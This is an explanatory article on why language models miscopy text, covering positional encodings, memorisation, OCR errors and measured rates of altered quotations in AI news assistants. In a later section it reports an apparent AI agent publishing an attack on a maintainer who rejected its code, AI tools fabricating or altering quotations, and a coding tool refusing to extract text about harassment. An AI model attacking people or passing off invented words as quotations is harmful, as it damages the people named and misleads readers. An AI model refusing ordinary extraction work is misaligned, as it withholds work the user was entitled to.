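Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, looked for errors of this sort in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had the models copy randomised paragraphs of lorem ipsum (mock Latin filler text), each about 500 tokens long. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens follow it in different parts of the paragraph. In copies that were close to the right length, errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens. Some errors were brief, but in others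 the model inserted a long run of text and never returned to the source.

Lorem ipsum's small vocabulary makes many of its tokens ambiguous to begin with, so the pattern is less striking, but it is still what context matching would produce. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, probably because grammar and meaning help to show which continuation is right. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers copied ordinary text less accurately when its words were shuffled. Access keys, DNA sequences and tables of readings offer little or no help from grammar or meaning.

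The direction of copying also matters. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a list of commit hashes, the random-looking identifiers that the version-control program Git assigns to saved changes. Llama models listed the hashes in the given order almost perfectly but did worse in reverse order. In these models, induction heads, which fetch the token *after* a match, were stronger than the heads that fetch the token before one. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specific task, removed the difference in direction in GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not the trouble with repetition. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the model copied strings of up to 200 tokens perfectly only when no token repeated.

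### Why position-based copying is hard to learn

A model represents the order of its tokens with a *positional encoding*. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). Before an attention head compares two tokens, RoPE rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position. The comparison then depends on the difference between the two angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. This makes it easy for a head to attend to the token four positions back, for example, but to copy a string exactly, it has to attend across a distance that changes with the string's length.

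*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proves that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five digits if its positional encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE does. It also proves that some choice of weights lets a two-layer transformer with RoPE copy every binary string up to some maximum length. This maximum increases if the weights are allowed to be larger. The extra layer helps because the model can first work out each token's position relative to the markers around the string, then use those positions to match each digit of the copy to its original. The proof does not show that training will find such weights.

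In the paper's experiments, training usually produced a different method. Small models trained on evenly mixed random digits copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one digit dominated. Context matching would have this effect, since long runs of one digit are rare in random strings. Small models trained on uneven strings copied every kind of string tested almost perfectly, but only up to 100 digits, the longest they had seen in training. Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary language, still made copying errors after fine-tuning on uneven strings.

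The researchers also examined the attention of a tiny RoPE model with two heads in its first layer and one in its second. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which could help the model track its position in the string. Some went to tokens at a fixed distance, which the researchers interpret as context matching. The head in the second layer attended to the correct digit, but also to wrong digits nearby at regular intervals. On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers broke up.

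The paper concludes that models combine the two methods, and that the position-based method fails on long strings while the context-based one fails on repetitive strings. This fits the results for the large models well, but the only direct evidence is attention maps for a few strings in one very small model. The paper does not report a test that switches off each attention pattern in turn, which would show whether that pattern causes the errors attributed to it.

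*Copying Under Repetition* identifies rounding as a further obstacle to copying strings of one letter. Attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token, and the hardware stores the running total with a limited number of digits. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 1s one at a time never changes the total. The paper proves that some transformers reach a similar point in a long run of identical tokens, after which one more token leaves the next prediction unchanged. If such a model has passed this point when it correctly writes the last letter, it won't stop there but will repeat the letter until it reaches its length limit, and making the model wider doesn't prevent this.

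This looks very much like the 79,984 characters from Qwen3.5, but the proof does not cover RoPE. It applies to simpler encodings that adjust attention scores by an amount that stops changing beyond some distance, and it assumes that the hardware adds the contributions one by one in order. In the study, small RoPE models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive, showed the same weakness. Near that length, they copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with long runs and only 26% of strings of one letter, although the last figure varied greatly between training runs.

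### Giving each token a row and a column

If the changing distance is the problem, a different positional encoding might remove it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proposes *2D-RoPE*, which treats text as a grid and gives each token a row number and a column number. The column number goes up by one with every token, and a line break starts a new row at column 0. Half of the rotations that RoPE applies to a vector depend on the row, and the other half depend on the column.

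```
Input : 0 1 1 0 1
Output : 0 1 1 0 1
```

In this layout, the next digit to copy is always one row up and one column to the right of the latest token, however long the string is. A single layer can therefore copy the string by looking up the token at that fixed offset. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 digits, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length.

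The researchers then trained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text and fine-tuned them to copy uneven binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings copied exactly at four lengths.

| Parameters | Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
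| 350 million | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

These comparisons are fair because the models in each pair differ only in their encoding. The grid did little or no harm to performance on other tasks. On a set of common-sense and general-knowledge tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter models averaged 45.9% with RoPE and 46.8% with 2D-RoPE. The paper also reports large gains on recursive strings, but the figures in its main results and appendix conflict. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at the longest length, one gives 87.3% and the other 1.8%.

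The paper also reports that its small 2D-RoPE models were far better than GPT-5.5 and the other leading models at both binary copying and list conversion. This is weaker evidence about the encoding, because the small models were fine-tuned on these tasks and the large ones were not.

Binary strings and lists on a single line suit the grid unusually well. In a 20-line passage, each original is about 20 rows above its copy, so the distance again depends on length, now measured in lines. A sentence quoted from the middle of a paragraph starts at a different column in the copy, shifted by an amount that depends on where the sentence stood. The experiments did not test either case, or the copying of prose, contracts or program code. They also did not test models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Even with the grid, a model that had found the right place could still replace "shall" with "must".

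2D-RoPE can't divide text into rows without line breaks. A variant, Auto-2D-RoPE, learns where each row should begin. It still copied strings longer than those in training when an asterisk replaced the line break.

*Copying Under Repetition* describes a rival solution that records each token's distance from the start of the string as a set of remainders. Position 100, for instance, leaves remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9 when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Positions less than 5,005 apart, the product of the four divisors, never share all four remainders. A two-layer model with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, copied about 98% of random strings between 2,000 and 5,000 letters long. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy fell to 0.35%. This failure at the predicted length is good evidence that the model was copying by position. The test was somewhat lenient, though, because the model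 received the correct preceding letters at every step instead of its own output, so an early mistake could not cause later ones.

### Long lists of decimals

Haque and colleagues tested a case with almost no repetition. They gave 11 open-weight models (3 to 236 billion parameters) lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked them to write Python code with a separate variable for each number. Each model ran 100 times for each list length and each of two prompt versions, for a total of 6,600 runs.

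| Numbers in the list | Average share of numbers found in the output | Runs with every number | Runs with none of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 41% | not reported |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% | 45.2% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% | 56.5% |

No model reproduced a full list of 300 or 500 numbers in any of 4,400 runs. Haque and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulty with "state tracking", since the model has no counter to record which numbers it has already written and has to work this out from the context at every step.

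Models may appear to lose their place because the software cut long answers off. Haque and colleagues raise this possibility but could not settle it because they did not analyse the raw outputs or their lengths. Their results make it look likely for the best models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got at most 269 numbers right on lists of 300 and at most 271 on lists of 500, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b got at most 265 and 259. If these models had been losing their place at random, their best scores should not have been almost the same for both list lengths. A cutoff near 270 numbers would have made a perfect score on lists of 300 impossible, however well the models copied.

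A limit on output cannot so easily explain the runs that contained none of the numbers, because an answer cut off halfway would still have its first half. On lists of 300, gpt-oss-20b typically got 214 numbers right, yet a quarter of its runs had none. Haque and colleagues call this "derailment", but the cause may be more mundane. Some of the models write out their reasoning before the answer, which may have used up the available output. If the software also limited the length of the prompt, it may have dropped some of the numbers or the instruction itself. A model that rounded the numbers or put them in scientific notation would also score zero, because the check looked for exact strings. Such rewriting would be the nearest thing to paraphrase in the experiment, but the scores don't show whether a model rewrote the numbers or lost its place.

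The lists of 100 are therefore the safest evidence, and model size doesn't explain the differences they show. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, copied all 100 numbers in 94.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, and five other models never did. The results show that many open models were unreliable at copying 100 long numbers into code. How many numbers the best of them could have copied without a limit is unknown.

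### Reasoning and code tools

A model that reasons before answering could number or count the items to track its position, which context matching does not provide. In the June 2026 tests, reasoning was off for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus and set to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results probably understate what these models could do with more reasoning.

The decimal lists allow a rough comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and the study's version of DeepSeek-R1, which appears to be the same model with further training to reason. On lists of 100 numbers, the R1 version copied every number in 94.5% of runs, compared with 66.5% for Llama 3.3. On lists of 300, however, it reproduced an average of 3.7% of the numbers, compared with 23.2% for Llama 3.3. Reasoning may have helped with the short lists and used up the space needed for the long ones, but the further training could also have changed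 other things.

Code tools help only if they spare the model from writing out the string. When a text exists only in the prompt, the model has to copy it into a program before the program can process it, and that copying is the task Haque and colleagues set. Veitsman and colleagues suggest giving models a copy-and-paste tool for this reason. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping long data in a separate file, so the model only has to write a few lines of code to load it.

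## When does a model write the text it expects instead of the text it was given?

A model can find the right place in the source and still write a different word from the one that appears there. Training teaches it which words usually follow which. In most text, these expectations match the source and help the model copy it, but they make copying harder when the source contains something unusual.

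Suppose the task is to repeat this line exactly:

> To be, or not to be, that is the problem.

The first nine words match *Hamlet*, so copying and memory favour the same tokens. At the tenth, copying raises the score of "problem" and memory raises the score of "question". The odds between the two words are

$$\frac{P(\text{problem})}{P(\text{question})} = c \times \frac{P_0(\text{problem})}{P_0(\text{question})}$$

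Here $P_0$ is the probability each word would have if the altered line were not in the context, and $c$ is the factor by which the line multiplies the odds in favor of its own word. Suppose $P_0$ is 0.999 for "question" and 0.0001 for "problem". If $c$ is a million, "problem" gets about 99% of the probability the two words share, and the copy is almost certainly right. If $c$ is only 1,000, "problem" gets about 9%, and the model will usually restore Shakespeare's word. If both words were equally likely to begin with, a factor of 1,000 would give the source word 99.9%.

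The numbers are invented, and a real model does not separate the two influences so neatly. But the example shows that a model can write the wrong word either because its expectation is very strong, as with a famous line, or because the signal from the source is weak, as with a blurred scan.

### Corrected mistakes and famous phrases

The best-known tests of strong expectations come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. In one of them, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat sentences. The prompt shows a few correct repetitions, followed by a sentence with something odd, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. In one example the odd word is "prios", and the prompt already contains the repetition up to that point.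 The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "prios" and "priors".

People find it trivial to choose the source word over the one they expect. Small models usually chose the source word too, but larger models failed more often. Accuracy began to recover at the largest sizes in several model families, though only in DeepMind's Chinchilla family was the largest model more accurate than the smallest.

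In another winner, Memo Trap, the model gets an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", along with the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares "heavy" with "fonder" as the next word. Most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than random guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model. Memo Trap is weaker evidence about copying because the altered line never appears in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model could begin with "fonder" and still reach "heavy" a few words later.

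These results are now dated, and the trend with size does not always hold. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. A single worked example in the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all the tasks that had shown inverse scaling. The original failures were therefore probably due in part to uncertainty about the task, since a prompt full of error-free sentences does not make clear that the model should also repeat mistakes.

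Newer models still have trouble making deliberate mistakes. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against habits from training. One prompt asks for a "spot-the-error" version of a passage, with a typing error in each of six listed adjectives and no other changes. The model's answer contained only some of the errors. The transcription tests below are better evidence of how recent models treat a mistake in a source, because this task requires adding mistakes rather than preserving them.

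Models also learn to repair damaged text without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean sequences and found that the models could still give correct outputs when parts of the input were missing, replaced or misspelled. Garg and Beck also studied this behaviour in five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Early layers made repairs at the damaged positions, and later layers gathered the effects at the position where the model writes its answer.

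Repairing typing errors helps a model answer questions that contain them, but it could cause mistakes in copying, because the repair begins well before the model writes anything. Garg and Beck tested arithmetic, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, not copying, so the link to miscopied text is an inference.

### Reading from an image

Much of the recent evidence comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of pages into text. Traditional OCR software recognises the shapes of characters. A *vision-language model* turns the picture into vectors and then writes the text as it would any other answer. It therefore has no source text tokens to match directly, and the vectors may hold little information about any one character.

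In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such model, DeepSeek-OCR, relies on expectation. The model compresses a page into a small number of vectors. At its most compressed setting, it averaged 88.0% precision on clean images of English text but only 19.8% on pages of random letters. In a similar comparison, the precision of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, fell only 4.9 percentage points, to 89.5%.

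The fall by itself shows that the model normally uses expectation to fill in what the compressed image lacks, and that this usually works. It failed in some outputs, where the model turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", and read "Squeaker" as "Square".

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran a similar test in Ancient Greek and Arabic, comparing five vision-language models with two traditional systems. They scrambled characters in the text, produced clear images of the result and measured the *character error rate*, which is the edit distance as a share of the text's length. In both languages, every vision-language model got worse by more than either traditional system:

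| Rise in character error rate (percentage points) | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
| Traditional systems | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

This result could mean that the models were guessing from language, or only that they are worse at reading unfamiliar sequences. Karamolegkou and colleagues took errors from real Greek scans and compared the probability of each wrong token with and without the image. In olmOCR, swapped words depended less on the image than misread letters did, as one would expect from guessing, but in Qwen3-VL-8B they depended on it more. The same fluent mistake can apparently come from guessing in one model and from misreading the page in another.

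### Old spelling, names and typing errors

On real documents, vision-language models often make fewer errors than traditional software, but their errors are harder to spot. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen vision-language model with TrOCR, a model built for text recognition, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Qwen's character error rate was 0.60%, against 1.05% for TrOCR. But Qwen changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". It also changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning.

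Both models had received further training on transcriptions that kept the original spelling, but Qwen still modernised some of the text. When Vesalainen and colleagues excluded the old long s, the two models normalised text at similar overall rates. TrOCR mostly separated joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar", while Qwen also updated whole spellings.

An explicit instruction does not reliably prevent this either. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR models and systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Where a system accepted a prompt, they told it to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72% with reasoning on, but it still corrected the misspelling "avejas", while leaving "permamentes" unchanged.

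Models also made changes much worse than tidied spelling, such as adding people to lists of names and replacing one country or person with another, usually where the page was perfectly legible. Where nothing was legible, different models supplied different words, although the prompt included a marker for unreadable text. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, an extra name is a serious error, yet it barely raises the error rate. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no frequencies, so the study doesn't show how common these errors are.

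The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* counts such errors in a single document, a 317-page Canadian report on a mass shooting. It ran the report through nine tools, several of them repeatedly. Each comparison covered about 70,000 words, so the two million in the title is presumably the total over about 30 conversions.

At first, Gemini Flash 3.5's output seemed to differ from the reference text in 3.34% of words. Nearly all of these differences were errors in the reference, which came from invisible text in the PDF. The testers then checked the remaining differences against the printed page.

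| Tool | Runs | Genuine changes to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.5, first prompt | 1 | four, including the surname "Mae" to "Mac" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy verbatim | 5 | none to two per run, such as "came" to "come" |
| Marker | 7 | the same seven in every run, including "denturist" to "dentist", plus some misread characters |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | the place name "Portapique" to "Portuguese" in every run, among others |
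| Equalify Reflow | 5 | up to three paraphrases per run, such as "firehall" to "firehouse", plus about 260 changed quotation marks |
| ABBYY FineReader 14, with French enabled | 1 | one, "Utøya" to "Utoya" |

ABBYY FineReader, traditional software without a language model, kept the report's typing error "enable theme to provide". Every tool built on a language model changed "theme" to "them".

Marker made the same seven corrections in every run, so they are very unlikely to be accidents of sampling. The model must have given the wrong word a higher probability each time. Reflow's paraphrases changed from run to run, which suggests that the alternatives were closer in probability. The instruction to copy verbatim seems to have helped Gemini, but the comparison rests on one run without it. Four changes in 70,000 words is a very good result by most standards, but they fall on words that someone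 might need to check, such as names and apparent mistakes.

### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

A clear source in plain text can also give a weak signal if it contains a *glitch token*, a vocabulary entry that the model cannot handle normally. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces interest in glitch tokens to the discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that triggered bizarre answers, and attributes these tokens mainly to irregularities in training. A token may be in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training text, so the model learns little about what it stands for.

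In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. Failure rates ranged from 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B (16,884 tokens) to 9.6% for Mistral-7B, an older model (3,058 tokens). The test required every byte to match, so some failures may be trivial, such as a missing space. Many of the failed tokens probably appear very rarely in ordinary text, but some look harmless. When a question contained "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of icons, one model described a game about building forts. It identified the library when the name was written with a space, as "fort awesome".

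Five of the models then had to copy text containing glitch tokens, including some on which models had failed only a spelling or counting test. The five models succeeded 39.5% of the time on average. Tang and colleagues then replaced each glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, where they could find a combination that worked. Accuracy rose to 65.7% with no change to the text or the model. So for many of these strings, the difficulty came from how the software had divided the text into tokens.

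### Recalling a text from training

When the source is not in the context, the model has no text there to correct its predictions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures exact and near-exact recall by giving a model 50 tokens of a passage and having it generate the next 50. Each generated token must be among the model's 40 most probable candidates.

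The probability of near-exact recall is the total probability of all versions within five edits, counted in tokens instead of characters. There are too many versions to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, just two replacements in 50 tokens allow more than a trillion. The method therefore keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, extends them, and adds up the probabilities of the finished ones within five edits. This total is a lower bound because the search may miss some versions.

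In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages each had less than a 0.1% chance of exact recall by Llama 2 70B but at least a 0.1% chance of near-exact recall. For 1,289 of them, the chance of exact recall was zero because the original wording included a token outside the 40 candidates. The chance of near-exact recall averaged 8.6% across all 1,606 and reached 86.3% in one case. The 7-billion-parameter model, the smallest in the family, had only 76 such passages.

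The changes are often tiny, and most leave the meaning alone. In one passage, a version with "money— that" instead of "money—that" had a probability of 77.7% by itself. Other changes involved spelling, punctuation or small differences in sentence structure. But a model can produce the altered version consistently. For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B gave the original a probability of 14.3% and a near match 14.8%. The near match is what the model would write at temperature 0, so anyone using that setting would normally get the slightly wrong text.

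A difference from the reference may also mean that the model has recalled another edition. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared a model's recovered text of the first Harry Potter book with a British copy. Most differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mommy" for "Mummy". One difference that looked like an invention came from printings before 2004. In those, Hagrid is taking the bike back to Sirius, whereas in the reference he plans to "get this bike away".

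A model can reproduce a memorised line even when the text leading up to it has changed. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab altered the opening sentence of the same book, replacing the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" and moving them to number twenty-one, and the model still produced "perfectly normal, thank you very much". As with *Hamlet*, a few familiar features are enough for the model to produce the whole phrase.

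The researchers also replaced parts of the model's internal state to find out what each recalled word depended on. The word "thank" depended on the Dursleys' name, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written. The researchers suggest that a model may memorise only some of a passage's words and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of language. If so, the filled-in words will be right where the original is predictable but are likely to differ from it elsewhere.

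Correct recall can therefore be partly prediction. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by training a model with and without a given string:

$$\text{memorisation} = \frac{L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}}$$

$L_{\text{with}}$ is the model's prediction error on the string when the training data include it, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest error it reaches when they don't. If these are 0.5 and 2, the score is 0.75. A score above zero means the model reproduces the string better than it could from general patterns alone. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorised the list. General patterns aren't enough to quote a poem or a statute, because replacing an unusual word with a predictable one makes the quotation wrong.

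### Pressures from training and deployment

A model's expectations come from its training, so changes in training can strengthen them. The clearest demonstration is *LinguDistill* (2026), which improved the language ability of a small vision model by training it to imitate a teacher model. On a test of reading nonsense strings, the comparison model failed on 4 of 50 items and the improved model failed on 11. The improved model read "PEAEC" as "peace", and in other tasks it sometimes rephrased a text instead of copying it. The samples are small, but the two models differ mainly in the imitation training.

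Training on tidied text can have a similar effect. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) describes earlier research on birth certificates in which models learned to transcribe and standardise middle names at the same time. The models sometimes invented middle names for people who had none.

The effect of tuning a model to follow instructions and please its users is less certain. On the Resisting Correction task, accuracy fell more steeply with model size in two families of tuned models than in untuned ones. This is evidence that such tuning can make unrequested correction worse. However, McKenzie and colleagues gave Anthropic's tuned models plain text instead of the dialogue format they had learned, which may have affected the results. These models are also several generations old. Haque and colleagues suspect that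 tuning for concise answers causes paraphrase, but this remains conjecture.

A repetition penalty is a setting in the sampling software meant to stop a model from repeating itself. A common version takes each token that has already appeared and, if its score is positive, divides the score by a fixed number. Some software counts tokens in the prompt as well as the output, so the penalty applies to every token of the source. Suppose "shall" scores 20 and "must", which does not appear in the source, scores 19. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the score of "shall" to 18.2, so the model writes "must" instead.

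A repetition penalty lowers the scores of words that have already appeared, so it can make a model write a wrong word when copying. Even a penalty that counts only the output affects a long copy, because words such as "the" have to recur. The number of real copying errors caused by the penalty is unknown, and it cannot explain errors that occur when the setting is off.

Measures meant to stop a model from reciting protected text could also distort a copy. The Stanford AI Lab researchers tested *unlearning*, further training meant to remove memorised passages from a model. They gave a model trained this way the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet with one word garbled. It continued correctly for a line and then wrote "But you, whose beauty is for aye the same", which is not in the poem. Suppressing recall can therefore lead a model to write a fluent imitation instead of the original, at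 least in this example.

Such measures may also make models paraphrase text that the user has supplied, but this is conjecture. A model trained to avoid long quotations might avoid them even when the user supplied the text. A filter that stops the output would leave a visible gap rather than a paraphrase.

### Where substitution is most and least likely

The risk is greatest when the source differs only slightly from something familiar, like "theme" for "them" in the Canadian report. Strange text is less risky if its words are intact. When Karamolegkou and colleagues shuffled words without changing their spelling, the vision-language models' error rates rose by at most 1.7 percentage points.

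A model is more likely to write the text it expects when the signal from the source is weak. Liang and colleagues replaced words with absurd ones such as "breadflutter" and tested DeepSeek-OCR at three levels of compression. Average precision fell by 11.2 points at the most compressed setting but only 0.6 at the least compressed. A glitch token weakens the signal in a different way, and dividing the same characters differently fixed that problem. When a model recalls text from training, it has no source to provide a signal, and the *Gatsby* results show that it can then come very close to the exact text without being able to produce it.

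Substitution is least likely in ordinary modern prose with a clear source, because the text the model expects nearly always matches it. Gemini's conversions of the Canadian report are the best example, especially those made with an instruction to keep mistakes. Software without a language model is even less likely to make this error, because it has no expected wording to substitute. ABBYY FineReader dropped a stroke from a Norwegian letter but never replaced one word with another.

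## How often do models alter quotations?

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that seemed to belong to an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out tasks on its own. An attack on him then appeared on the account's website, and he described the events on his blog. The Ars Technica article included quotations attributed to the blog that Shambaugh had not written.

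Ars Technica published an article containing fabricated quotations and took it down the same day. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirmed that one of them, "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", does not appear in the blog of the man it was attributed to. In an *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site later dismissed Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, according to Futurism.

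Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints a statement from Edwards explaining what happened. He said he was working with a fever and wanted verbatim extracts from the blog post for his outline. He first tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words from that conversation and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the blog.

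It is well established that the sentences are not Shambaugh's, that an AI tool produced them and that Edwards did not check them. The only evidence that ChatGPT had the real post in its context is Edwards's statement, which does not include the conversation. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed instead that a chatbot asked to fetch quotations might have made some up because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. Edwards's account is more credible because it is first-hand and because pasting in the text would have got round the block.

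But even Edwards's version doesn't establish who added the quotation marks. If ChatGPT presented its own wording as Shambaugh's, it altered his words without saying so. If Edwards asked only about the refusal and ChatGPT replied with a summary, the chatbot may have made no copying error, and the paraphrase became a false quotation only in his notes.

Cases like this one, or the false quotations found in court filings, become known because somebody notices them. Measuring how often quotations are wrong requires checking a whole set of quotations, including the accurate ones.

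### Quotations in answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this for news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and some added their own. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants gave more than 3,000 answers, and the main results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

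Of these, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. Journalists at the broadcasters found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of those responses. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. That leaves a combined rate of roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

This figure differs from the share of answers that would fail an exact match, because the study counts an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user. A harmless change of wording might therefore count as a minor issue or none. An accurately worded quotation could also count as an error if the answer named the wrong speaker. ChatGPT, for instance, credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", when the words came from his economy minister.

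The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) separates two ways in which the words themselves can be wrong. A *fabricated* quotation is completely invented. An *altered* quotation partly matches something that the person did say. One answer from Perplexity, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, contained both. It included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere, one attributed to the city council and one to the Unite union. It also reworded a real statement by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham:

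| In the BBC article | In Perplexity's answer |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

This is an almost pure case of paraphrase drift. The new version keeps the sum of £8,000 and the general complaint but changes nearly every other phrase. It is also milder, and it narrows her complaint, since an employer can mitigate a pay cut in ways other than paying compensation.

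Other alterations changed the meaning more. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a general principle into a verdict on Türkiye. Gemini made smaller changes to a line from a French satirical programme. The speaker had said "c'était pas", omitting the "ne" as people often do in spoken French. Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas", which changes the tense and restores the "ne", and added "non, non" at the end. Restoring the "ne" resembles the tidying of spellings in transcripts of old documents.

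It is sometimes hard to tell whether the assistant changed the words. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, who had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do". The Radio-Canada evaluator said several news outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, so ChatGPT may have repeated a loose report fairly accurately.

It can also be hard to tell an altered quotation from a fabricated one. A thorough paraphrase may share almost no words with the original, so a reader who does not recognise the source sentence will think the quotation was invented. Fisher called the Ars Technica quotations fabricated, while Edwards described them as a paraphrase. The journalists in the EBU study gave each answer a single rating for its direct quotations, so the 12% figure does not separate altered quotations from invented ones.

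### The BBC's earlier test

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024 with 100 questions about the news. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that 62 answers contained quotations from BBC articles. The BBC found that eight quotations, none of them from ChatGPT, differed from the cited article or did not appear in it, an error rate of 13%.

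That percentage is the number of altered or missing quotations divided by the number of answers. Owen (2025) gives the BBC's wording, that 13% of the *quotes* were altered or missing, but this would be correct only if each answer contained exactly one quote. The sample is also small, so even if the eight errors came from eight different answers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

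The similar figures, 13% and then 12%, don't show that quoting stayed equally unreliable, because the earlier test counted only quotations from the BBC and used paid versions of three of the assistants. For a fairer comparison, the EBU compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. There is no separate comparison for quotations.

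In October 2025 the EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October results. Those results describe assistants from May and June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, both of which are now several releases old.

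### Quotations from clinical guidelines

A more recent study, *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), tested 14 models under conditions much better suited to copying. Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient.

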